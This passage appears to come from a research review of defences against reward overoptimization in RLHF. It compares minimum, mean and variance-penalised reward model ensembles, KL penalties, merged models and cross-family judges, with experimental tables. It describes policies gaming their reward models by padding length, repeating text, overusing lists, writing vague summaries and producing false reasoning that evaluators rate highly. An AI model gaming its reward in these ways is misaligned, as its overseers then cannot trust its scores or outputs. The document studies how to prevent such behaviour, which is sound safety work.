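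The choice of aggregation rule mattered more for PPO than for best-of-n. With noisy labels and ensemble members of 7 million parameters, the policy trained on the minimum reward beat policies trained on single members 57.9% of the time. The variance penalty won 59.0% of the time and the mean 50.8%, with standard deviations of three to four percentage points. With members of 1.3 billion parameters, the variance penalty won 63.1% of the time and the mean 56.2%. One likely reason is that PPO can move towards replies that the initial policy would almost never produce, where the members' scores can differ more.

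#### Further checks

The advantages of the ensembles persisted when Coste and colleagues reversed 35% of the labels instead of 25%, and when they changed the amount of training data. The advantages also persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the policy. The policy learned more slowly from these larger models, so the researchers extended training to 6,000 steps.

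Going from three members to four brought a noticeable gain, but a fifth usually added little. Five is still a common choice. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), for example, uses five members in each of its mean, minimum and variance-penalised baseline ensembles.

In another check, Coste and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps with noisy labels and β = 0.01. The ensembles' gold scores stayed stable, and they conclude that ensembling removes the need for early stopping. They also suggest that performance would stay close to its best however long training continued. That suggestion is too strong for a test of one reward model size and one value of β. A KL penalty also limits how far the policy eventually moves, so the stability may come partly from the penalty.

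They also tracked the variance between members' scores during PPO. With clean labels, it almost tripled when the policy trained on the mean but grew only slightly under the variance penalty. With noisy labels, it started much higher, then grew about 2.5-fold under the mean and about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 reduced the final variance slightly.

This fits the idea that a policy trained on the mean gains reward by moving towards replies that some ensemble members overrate. However, training against variance would keep the variance low even if variance were unrelated to errors. The gold score was also higher, which is more informative.

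In the sample replies, the ensemble corrected repetition but missed a factual error. One prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The PPO policy trained on a single reward model named the right airport, but then repeated that it was "a major hub" until the reply became absurdly long. The policy trained on the ensemble's minimum reward gave a shorter and more varied answer, but placed the airport 43 miles away, about three times the real distance. Small reward models can learn to penalize repetition, but they may be unable to detect a wrong distance, and taking the lowest score does not help if no member of the ensemble can detect the error.

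### Later simulations with the same defences

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a KL penalty and a minimum-reward ensemble separately, as baselines for its own method. The policy, Alpaca-7B, was five times as large as the one Coste and colleagues used. An 8-billion-parameter gold model relabelled 30,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion or 2.7 billion parameters. Each ensemble had four members, which differed only in random seed.

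Most of the baselines, including the ensembles, still overoptimized. Dai and colleagues attribute the ensembles' overoptimization to unfamiliar replies that all the members overrate. The description of the ensemble baselines mentions no KL penalty, and Coste and colleagues also found that, without one, taking the minimum reward reduced exploitation but did not end it. The newer result therefore supports the need for a second defence, but does not show how well the ensembles would have worked with a KL penalty.

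Dai and colleagues tried several KL penalty coefficients with a single reward model. Gold reward rose consistently only while the policy stayed near its starting point. This agrees with the view that a KL penalty prevents exploitation of the reward model mainly by limiting how far the policy moves.

Their experiments also provide direct evidence of distribution shift. They trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data, and called a reply "unsupported" if it contained a token to which this model assigned almost no probability. In three runs of plain PPO, the share of unsupported replies grew as training continued. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of pairs with supported replies, but on only 58–62% of pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the proxy lost most of its advantage over chance on the replies that the policy was learning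 to write.

Replies stayed shorter under the minimum, which was its one visible advantage over the variance penalty. Under the variance penalty and plain PPO, they grew almost to the maximum length. Dai and colleagues attributed the difference to the minimum being conservative.

In a repeat of the experiment with the smaller AlpacaFarm dataset, the proxy reward model was less accurate, and both plain PPO and PPO on the ensemble's minimum reward began to overoptimize earlier. An ensemble therefore still needs good reward models, because its members can all be poor for the same reason, such as too little data.

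In a further experiment, Dai and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used GPT-4o instead of the gold model to compare replies from policies saved at two points in training. They also converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

| Policy | Win rate against the initial policy | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
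| Initial policy | 50.0% | 1178 |
| Plain PPO, 79 steps | 50.8% | 1182 |
| Plain PPO, 158 steps | 46.8% | 1164 |
| Minimum, 79 steps | 53.2% | 1202 |
| Minimum, 158 steps | 51.8% | 1195 |

Plain PPO ended up worse than the initial policy. The policy trained on the ensemble's minimum reward stayed slightly better than the initial policy, though its win rate fell between the two checkpoints. In a direct comparison after 158 steps, GPT-4o preferred its replies to plain PPO's 54% of the time. The results have no error bars, and a difference of one or two points could be chance. They are stronger evidence that using the minimum limited the damage than that it produced a much better policy.

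Too much caution can do more harm than exploitation. Wang and colleagues ran a gold-model benchmark with no explicit KL penalty, in which gold reward peaked at 1.20 with PPO and 1.27 with GRPO, a related algorithm that judges each reply against others to the same prompt. When they trained the policy for the worst case over all reward functions within a certain distance of the learned one, the peak was only 0.79. This worst case differs from the lowest score in an ensemble because it includes reward functions that no trained member would resemble. Still, the result shows that pessimism can lower the highest gold reward a policy reaches, even before exploitation sets in.

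Other recent simulations do not retest minimum-reward ensembles. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses the gold-model design with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, but compares against a variance-penalised ensemble.

Researchers have reproduced the rise and fall of true reward with several families of models. They have also confirmed at a larger scale that using the minimum on its own reduces exploitation but doesn't end it. There is much less evidence for the most useful claim, that a minimum-reward ensemble needs only a twentieth of the KL penalty. Dai and colleagues did not vary β for their ensembles, so the evidence still comes mostly from the original experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

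### What a gold model leaves out

The noise in these simulations is much easier to overcome than human bias. Suppose people prefer reply A to reply B with probability p. After a random 25% of the labels have been reversed, A wins with probability

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

If p is above one half, so is the new probability. A reward model with enough data would therefore rank the replies correctly, but with smaller differences between their scores. But if labellers favour long replies because they look thorough, more labels from the same people only make the reward model reproduce that bias more accurately.

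Ensembles are also well suited to random noise. Coste and colleagues trained all five members on the same reversed labels, but the reversals were unrelated to the content of the replies, so there was no false rule for all the members to learn. Each member probably fitted the noise differently, depending on its random seed. In the model that Afrin and Shihab use, this would mostly increase the members' separate errors, not the shared error, which taking the minimum doesn't remove. This may be why the ensembles gained more with noisy labels than with clean ones. A simulation in which the noise consistently favoured some feature, such as length or confidence, would be a harder and more realistic test.

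Using one gold model for both labels and evaluation hides another kind of error. Any reply that the gold model overrates counts as good, even if people would dislike it. The gold model and the proxies are all fine-tuned language models, so they may well overrate some of the same replies. Gao and colleagues say their results might not transfer to real use partly because the reward models are correlated. They add that the design omits any mismatch between the labels and what people want, such as when labellers choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using human preference data.

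Both omissions probably make the defences look better than they are, because they remove errors that neither a minimum nor a modest KL penalty would catch. The gold model may also score an unusual but excellent reply too low, in which case the simulation would record a real improvement as exploitation.

The models in these experiments are small. The largest policy in the ensemble experiments had 7 billion parameters, and the gold models had between 6 and 8 billion. Gold reward peaked at about the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect similar behaviour in larger ones, but the finding comes from only two sizes. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once a model is capable enough to actively manipulate its reward model, which they do not think their own policies could do.

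Finally, the reward model stays fixed throughout these runs, whereas a developer can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest replies and retrain it. Gao and colleagues use their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, the final gold reward is

d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

Retraining thus adds b·d·log k, so four rounds would add about 1.4·b·d. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for unlimited rounds. Retraining can correct an error that every member of an ensemble shares, because people judge the replies that exploit it. Coste and colleagues leave open whether an ensemble would bring similar gains when its members are regularly retrained.

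## Experiments with human preference data

The label noise in the simulations was random, and ensembles handle random noise well, but human labels also contain consistent biases, which every member of an ensemble can learn. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human labels in a study released in 2023 and revised in 2024. Their results are less favourable to ensembles, and to taking the minimum in particular, than those of Coste and colleagues.

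### Tasks, ensembles and graders

In the study's first task, the policy summarises Reddit posts, and the reward models learn from comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. In another, the policy writes the next turn of a chat assistant's conversation. The comparisons for this task come from Bai and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues split the 44,000 examples evenly between the reward models and the policy. The remaining task is to summarise news articles without adding claims that the article doesn't support. Its reward models learn from pairs of texts labelled for whether one follows from the other, rather than from comparisons between replies.

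For each task and size, the researchers trained 25 T5 reward models and built ensembles of five from them. All five members of a fine-tune ensemble came from the same pretraining run, while each member of a pretrain ensemble came from a different run.

Eisenstein and colleagues graded the results with models instead of human judges. The first grader was a larger T5 reward model, which agreed with human choices between summaries 79.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the best of the smaller sizes. On dialogue, the figures were 71.5% and 69.2%. This grader was trained on the same comparisons as the models whose work it graded, so it may share their errors. They therefore added a second grader, a large version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not been trained on the comparisons. They asked it which of two replies was better, eight times in each order, and took the majority answer. This took a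 lot of computation, so they used it only for the largest reward models.

The researchers used best-of-n with up to 64 samples for the Reddit summaries and up to 32 for dialogue. For PPO, they trained a separate policy at each value of β for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, and evaluated only the final policy from each run.

### Agreement on familiar replies, disagreement on new ones

The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation in accuracy of less than one percentage point on both the Reddit and the dialogue data. A developer looking only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer one model to another, or to expect them to disagree.

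The reward models disagreed once one of them was used to select outputs. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, its average score for the chosen summaries was 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random draw. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored the chosen summaries at 2.63 on average, and models from other runs scored them at only 2.35. Measured by the models from other runs, about a quarter of the apparent gain was spurious. Scores from the same run showed less than half of that overstatement, because those models had inherited many of the same errors. The gap between a model's own scores and those of models from other runs was no smaller for large reward models than for small ones.

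When picking one summary out of 16, two of the largest reward models agreed only 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs, compared with 57% if they came from the same run. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time.

Every 2,000 steps of PPO training, Eisenstein and colleagues drew five summaries per post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, and it fell most when the KL coefficient β was low and the two models came from different pretraining runs. Taking the minimum reward or penalizing variance can discourage exploitation only if the reward models disagree more as training goes on.

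### What the minimum achieved in best-of-n

With the largest reward models, summaries chosen from 64 candidates by a pretrain ensemble's mean reward beat the reference policy's summaries 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble's mean and 85.3% for a single reward model. These win rates come from the larger T5 grader. PaLM 2 also rated the pretrain ensemble's summaries as better, by a statistically significant margin. On dialogue, it rated both types of ensemble above single models, with no significant difference between the two types.

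Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the minimum and judged it worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, though their detailed results are more mixed. The table shows the T5 grader's average score for the chosen replies, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble, mean | Fine-tune ensemble, minimum | Pretrain ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, minimum |
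| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | −0.244 | −0.220 | −0.177 | −0.130 | −0.086 |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 0.280 | 0.342 | 0.348 | 0.549 | 0.475 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 0.585 | 0.695 | 0.638 | 0.831 | 0.735 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 0.600 | 0.635 | 0.604 | 0.691 | 0.624 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 0.730 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.847 | 0.770 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 0.811 | 0.884 | 0.814 | 0.932 | 0.858 |

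The minimum beat a single model in every row. It also beat the mean for summaries with the smallest reward models and roughly tied with it for fine-tune ensembles of the middle size, but the mean did better everywhere else. On dialogue with fine-tune ensembles of the largest models, averaging improved on a single model by 0.073 points and taking the minimum by only 0.003, so using the minimum instead of the mean removed almost all the benefit of having five models.

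Theory predicts this ranking when ensemble members disagree as much about good replies as about bad ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem for small reward models on the summary task, which would explain why more cautious rules did better there.

However, best-of-n is a mild test because choosing the best of 64 draws moves the policy at most 3.2 nats from the reference policy, and there is less for the minimum to correct when the replies are still familiar to the reward models. The differences between the aggregation rules are also small, and the results have no error bars. With a pretrain ensemble at the largest size, the minimum's win rate on summaries was 88.3%, less than two percentage points below the mean's.

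### How ensembles and the KL penalty worked together

PPO moved the policies much further than best-of-n did, and exploitation of the reward models became visible. As β fell, PPO's objective kept improving while the T5 grader's score began to drop. This happened most with single reward models, often with fine-tune ensembles, and with pretrain ensembles only when the members were the smallest size.

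For a given KL divergence from the reference policy, pretrain ensembles generally achieved a higher grade than fine-tune ensembles or single models. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty and better reward models complement each other. With a pretrain ensemble of the largest summary models, the mean scored 0.64 points higher than a single model at β = 0.01, 0.41 higher at β = 0.03 and 0.18 higher at β = 0.1, but no higher at β = 0.3. A strong penalty keeps the policy so close to the reference policy that the quality of the reward hardly matters.

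The same results can also be used to check the claim that a weaker KL penalty is enough when an ensemble is used. The next table shows the β at which each method's policy received its highest grade.

| Task and reward model size | Single model: best β | Grade | Pretrain ensemble, mean: best β | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.03 | −0.34 |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 0.01 | 2.04 |
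| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.05 | 1.75 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 0.05 | 1.83 | 0.025 | 2.29 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 0.025 | 2.32 | 0.01 | 2.65 |

In five of the six rows, the ensemble's best penalty was between a third and a half as strong as the single model's, and its best grade was higher in all six. In four rows, the ensemble's best β was the lowest tested at that size, so an even weaker penalty might have worked. Averaging narrows the spread of the scores a little, which makes any given β act more strongly. But if the members' scores had a correlation of 0.7, the spread would shrink by only 13%, far too little to explain a factor of two or three. A change of scale also couldn't raise the best grade.

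This is good independent support for combining an ensemble with a weak penalty, although the reduction is much smaller than the factor of 20 that Coste and colleagues reported for the minimum with noisy labels. The two factors are hard to compare, because the earlier one was for eliminating exploitation altogether and this one is for getting the highest grade.

This evidence supports averaging, though. Eisenstein and colleagues published detailed PPO results for the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, but not for the minimum. The mean minus the standard deviation is the closest substitute, since it deducts only somewhat less than the minimum when members' errors are normally distributed. It had no consistent advantage over the mean, even where exploitation was worst. With the smallest dialogue models at β = 0.025, the single model's policy scored −0.35. Subtracting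 the standard deviation raised a fine-tune ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered a pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. Coste and colleagues had found that a variance penalty clearly beat the mean under PPO, but on human preference data, whether the members differed in pretraining or only in fine-tuning made more difference than how their scores were combined.

PaLM 2 graded more harshly than the T5 grader. Its grades also showed pretrain ensembles reaching equal or better win rates at a lower divergence, but win rates fell as policies moved further from the reference, in runs where the T5 grader had detected less exploitation. The T5 grader, which learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, appears to overrate some of the replies that exploit them, so the grades in the two tables are probably too high at low β.

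### The case against the earlier simulations

Eisenstein and colleagues draw more negative conclusions than Coste and colleagues about whether ensembles can eliminate exploitation. They attribute the difference partly to Coste and colleagues' simulations, which used synthetic labels, varied only the fine-tuning seed, and traced reward against KL divergence within a single training run. A policy that reaches a divergence of 10 nats halfway through a run may not be the best policy at that distance, because longer training under a stronger penalty might find a better one. Comparing rewards along such a curve can therefore mix up how good a reward is with how quickly PPO learns from it.

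The objection to the labels is the most serious, because random label noise does not give the ensemble members a shared bias. The objection about training curves is fair but weaker, because Coste and colleagues also compared final policies at several values of β and continued one comparison for 10,000 steps. The point about seeds favours ensembles, since it implies that members with separate pretraining would have done better in the simulations as well.

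The new study also involves simulation, despite its human labels, because its graders are language models, one of which is closely related to the reward models. It found that some exploitation remains with an ensemble and a small KL penalty, but this does not directly contradict the earlier result. With the smallest summary models, using the mean of the pretrain ensemble led to a grade of −0.82 at β = 0.01, down from −0.34 at β = 0.03. Coste and colleagues had eliminated exploitation at β = 0.01, but they used the minimum or a variance penalty, and their reward models' scores had a different scale. The two studies conflict over how far the success of ensembles generalises, though neither repeats the other's test.

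### Exploits that the members shared

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the policies' replies with the human comparison data to see what the remaining exploitation looked like. They used middle-sized reward models and the mean of a pretrain ensemble, and identified five changes that the ensemble did not prevent.

In the dialogue comparison data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were formatted as lists. After training at β = 0.05, the share rose to about 50% for the policy trained on the ensemble and for three of the five policies each trained on a single member.

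Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length under the ensemble at β = 0.01. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, but even the ones they preferred were much shorter than those the policy learned to write. The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post also doubled. This is weaker evidence of increased copying than it seems, because a summary twice as long would contain twice as much copied text even if the proportion stayed the same.

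On the news task, by contrast, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, for the ensemble and all of its members. The reward models may have been right to score these summaries highly, because a short, vague summary makes few claims that could be false. If so, the problem is rewarding factual accuracy alone, and no aggregation rule can correct it, since every member accurately estimates the wrong quantity. Eisenstein and colleagues think ensembles improved results on the news task only slightly, and separate pretraining made little difference there, because writing this way is a simple strategy that earns high rewards from every member.

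Training exaggerated a length bias that was already in the labels. The preference for lists doesn't appear in the labels, so a developer could not have found it by inspecting the comparisons for bias. The reward models must have acquired it in some other way, possibly from the corpus or architecture they all shared.

These measurements record changes in style, and nobody asked people whether the new replies were worse. Lists can be useful, and some readers want a longer summary. But a sixfold rise in a format that labellers neither favoured nor disfavoured is strong evidence that the policy was optimising for the reward models' scores rather than the labellers' preferences.

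Taking the minimum might have limited the rise in lists, because the policies trained on two of the five members did not reach the same level. If those two members scored lists lower than the others did, the minimum would have given lists a lower reward than the mean. It would have limited short news summaries much less, because every member rewarded them.

### Why members agree far from their data

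Eisenstein and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, explain why an ensemble may fail to become less certain as replies become less familiar. Near the decision boundary, where the comparisons leave it unclear which reply is better, small differences between members lead to different rankings, and the spread of the scores reflects real uncertainty. Far from the data, members can all extend the same trend, so their scores can agree even on unfamiliar replies.

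An invented example shows how this can make the minimum ineffective. Suppose the summaries in the comparison data have about 30 words, and people slightly prefer longer ones. Five ensemble members learn to add between 0.04 and 0.06 points per extra word, and all give a typical 30-word summary a score of zero. At 60 words, their scores are 1.2, 1.35, 1.5, 1.65 and 1.8. The members now disagree, and the minimum is 0.3 points below the mean. But the minimum has still risen by 1.2 points, so a policy trained on it still gets a higher reward for writing longer summaries. Only a member that scored very long summaries lower could prevent this, and training on comparisons between summaries of about 30 words would not produce one.

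Other uncertainty estimates that don't account for distance from the data, including dropout, have the same weakness. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that represent this distance explicitly, such as Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples.

A KL penalty increases with distance from the reference policy, whether or not the ensemble members agree. In the example, a weak penalty would let the summaries grow, but not without limit. This is the main way the penalty compensates for a weakness of the ensemble, although it measures distance from the reference policy rather than from the comparisons.

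### Language models as judges

Two studies from 2026 replace trained T5 reward models with newer and more varied judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, January 2026) trained a policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on other language models' evaluations of its answers. The policy solved problems from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school mathematics questions. The reward for each solution was the log probability that an evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" The reward did not use the correct answers, but the researchers could use them to measure the true result.

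With the policy evaluating itself, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as fast as when training used the correct answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become full of repetitions of the final answer and unsupported claims that no other answer was logically possible.

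The next experiment used an ensemble of four evaluators. Three were frozen models from other families (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo), and the fourth was the current policy itself. The average reward was smoother, but accuracy again collapsed late in training while the reward continued to rise. The policy had learned patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly.

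This failure is more informative than the use of an average might suggest, because averaging log probabilities gives extra weight to a sceptical evaluator. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the plain average is about 75%, but averaging the logarithms gives a probability of about 31%. A single firm objection would therefore have reduced the reward substantially.

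Even so, the experiment doesn't test a KL penalty combined with a minimum-reward ensemble. Rentschler and Roberts did not try taking the minimum score, and the training objective they give has no KL term. If most but not all evaluators endorsed the false reasoning, the minimum might have reflected the score of one that didn't. One of the four evaluators also changed along with the policy, and none was trained on human preferences. The result shows that four models from different developers can all misjudge the same bad answers in a setup that averages their scores and has no KL penalty.

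Showing the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the training problems helped more than adding evaluators did. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer run, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This agrees with the theoretical result that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal a shared error.

In August, Afrin and Shihab published audits of existing reward models under best-of-n. One audit used five reward models: three from the DeBERTa family, one based on Gemma-2B and one based on Mistral-7B. A separate Llama-based reward model measured quality. Two small language models wrote the replies, and Afrin and Shihab selected the reply with the highest mean score across the five models from each set of 32.

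Averaging a panel of four members from three families, instead of using one member, reduced the overstatement of the selected reply's quality by 33% for one generator and 46% for the other. It reduced the loss of quality relative to the best available reply by only 10% and 16%. So averaging made the scores less inflated but did not improve the selection much. This panel's effective size was estimated at about 1.5, though random errors in the Llama model may have made that estimate too low. Afrin and Shihab treat the reductions as descriptive because the audit compared only a few panels and did not pair the results prompt by prompt.

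Another of their audits did include the minimum. It used 320 GSM8K problems, where an exact match with the known answer reliably measures quality, and tested five reward models in every possible combination. When all five were used to choose the best of 32 solutions, the minimum selected a correct solution for 13 of the 120 test problems and the mean for 12. The best single model selected a correct solution for 9, and a perfect selector would have done so for about 44. The one-problem difference between the minimum and the mean is well within chance.

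The rules differed more in how far they overstated the solutions they selected. After adjustment for each rule's average level, the minimum and every other rule except a weighting based on the covariance of the judges' errors did worse than the mean. This is consistent with the minimum being a noisier estimate than the mean. Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

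Only 3% of the policy's solutions in that audit were correct, and the audit involved no reinforcement learning. It is therefore evidence that the minimum has no large advantage in selecting among ordinary samples, but weaker evidence about what happens when a policy is optimized against the minimum.

Afrin and Shihab also compared two reward models from different families as measures of quality. The two models' rankings of replies had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one model tended to prefer what the other rejected. When an experiment uses a single model as its final judge, its conclusion about an ensemble can therefore depend on which model the researchers chose.

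### Errors that cross model families

The obvious way to address shared errors is to build the ensemble from different developers' models. Three studies measure how much language models' mistakes differ, but none tests reward models during training.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

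Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an architecture, with each factor adding about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard. But most of the agreement remained even when models shared neither. For example, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture.

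Their third dataset is closer to reward modelling. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between the errors was about 0.65. At that correlation, an ensemble of five would have an effective size of 1.4, and adding more members could not raise it above about 1.5. The true correlation may be lower, because any quirk in the human ratings counts as an error that all the models share.

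Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for a complication. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, simply because they are accurate. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

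It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each option. The researchers applied it to 130 models and compared each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and a different architecture did not seem enough to avoid it.

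The same study found that language models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model to be right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The effect remained for all nine judges after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. If reward models behave the same way, ensemble members from the policy's own model family would tend to miss the mistakes the policy is most likely to make. Coste and colleagues used Pythia models for both their policies and their ensembles.

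The most relevant quantity for the minimum is how often all members are wrong at once, which the average correlation between their errors does not determine. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports both for a panel of nine language models on a classification task. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective panel size of 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges answered "contradiction" too often. This mistake accounted for about half of the confusions on those items, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of the data.

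## Comparisons with other remedies, and reported use

Shared errors limit how much extra ensemble members can help, and each full member requires more computation. Other remedies try either to provide an ensemble's protection with less computation or to catch errors that its members share. Few of the experiments compare these remedies with a minimum-reward ensemble combined with a small KL penalty, so it is hard to say whether they improve on it.

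### Cheaper ensembles

Putting several scoring heads on one network is the way to keep using the minimum reward that takes the least compute. Ahmed and colleagues compared this design with a single reward model and with a full ensemble of three separate models, which also used the minimum. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion, all from the OPT family of open language models. They ran PPO for 15 epochs so that overoptimization had time to appear.

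With a single reward model, gold reward rose and then fell. The three heads reached about the same gold reward as the three separate models, on average over three seeds, with one pass over the comparisons instead of three. The paper's PPO objective includes a KL term, so the full ensemble reasonably represents the combined defence. But the paper reports the results only as curves, and all the separate models came from the same pretrained network. In the experiments on human preference data, ensemble members that came from the same pretrained network shared many errors, so matching them is a modest achievement.

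Ahmed and colleagues suggest that three heads may be about the best number, because more could add noise instead of useful diversity. This limit may apply only to heads that share a network, since Coste and colleagues found that four separate models worked noticeably better than three.

Zhai and colleagues tested their LoRA ensemble on summarization, with a policy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6 billion. Training the policy on the members' mean score still led to clear overoptimization, even though the members had been trained to differ from one another. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of the members' scores from the mean removed the overoptimization and raised the gold reward. The full method also includes a KL term.

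The proxy reward ended lower with the penalty. Zhai and colleagues think this may be because the penalty discouraged unfamiliar replies whether they were good or bad. They also acknowledge that it may be too cautious about high-quality replies close to the training data. In theory, taking the ensemble's minimum reward has the same drawback.

Making the ensemble members more diverse improved the disagreement signal. With ordinary LoRA members, disagreement rose quickly as the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy increased to 50 nats. This made it hard to distinguish good replies from those of over-optimised policies, which were at roughly 50 to 100 nats. With the more diverse members, disagreement rose gradually over the whole range.

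Some of the method's advantage over ordinary RLHF may come from better reward models. On chat data, the diverse LoRA ensemble picked the preferred reply 72.0% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The paper doesn't compare the method with an ensemble that uses the minimum reward. Its chat experiment used a gold model of only 3 billion parameters, smaller than the reward model it was judging. The paper's justification was that the gold model had been trained on more data.

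### Merging the members into one model

Averaging the members' weights instead of their scores gives a single reward model that takes no more computation to run than one member. Ramé and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as WARM (weight averaged reward models). If the members differ only in a linear head on the same features, the averaged model's score is exactly the mean of their scores. In deeper networks this is only approximately true, and only when the members' weights are close together. Weight averaging can therefore replace the mean with less computation, but it can't replace the minimum, because the merged model gives only one score, which doesn't show how much the members disagree.

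Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the ensemble members inside one network and then merge them. They make eight copies, called experts, of a feed-forward layer, the part of a language model that processes each token separately. One expert handles every token with a fixed weight of 0.75. For each token, a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven and divides the remaining weight among them. After training the network on human comparisons, they average the eight experts back into one ordinary layer. They set the weights of the other seven experts with a short calibration on 1,000 comparisons.

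They did compare their method with the combined defence. The rival ensembles had four members with different seeds, and PPO ran with β = 0.01, the value Coste and colleagues had recommended. All the models in this comparison were based on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 nano judged the replies:

| Experts active in training | Opponent | Merged model wins | Tie | Opponent wins |
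| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Ensemble, mean | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |
| 4 | Ensemble, minimum | 27.0% | 63.4% | 9.6% |
| 4 | Ensemble, variance-penalised | 16.5% | 73.9% | 9.6% |
| 6 | Ensemble, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| 6 | Ensemble, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| 6 | Ensemble, variance-penalised | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The merged model with four active experts lost narrowly to the mean but beat the minimum easily. This suggests, only indirectly, that the minimum was the weakest of the three ensembles. Coste and colleagues found the opposite order under PPO, with labels from a gold model. Here the labels came from people, and the result is closer to what Eisenstein and colleagues found with human labels. The minimum also requires a step that fixes the members' zero points, and Fu and Xue don't describe one.

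The experiment is a weak test of these methods because the reward models were poor. On comparisons of helpful replies, the merged model with six active experts matched human preferences 57.6% of the time, the ensemble minimum 54.8%, and a single reward model 44.6%, which is worse than guessing. The policy trained with the best merged model beat the pre-PPO policy on 36.4% of prompts and lost on 29.3%.

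Merging did not end exploitation either. Gold reward fell after its peak, although it stayed well above that of a single reward model. When Fu and Xue left six active experts unmerged, the peak was lower but gold reward kept rising through most of training, so merging may have given up some robustness for speed. The result also depended on the shared expert's weight. When the weight was 0.1 instead of 0.75, proxy reward climbed late in training while gold reward fell. A WARM baseline made from three reward models generally had lower gold reward than the versions with four or six active experts.

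The merged model needs less computation than the four-member ensemble. It scored a batch of 32 replies in 0.38 seconds, the same as an ordinary reward model, while the ensemble took 1.54 seconds. Training the merged model took about two hours, compared with one hour for a single model and four for the ensemble.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

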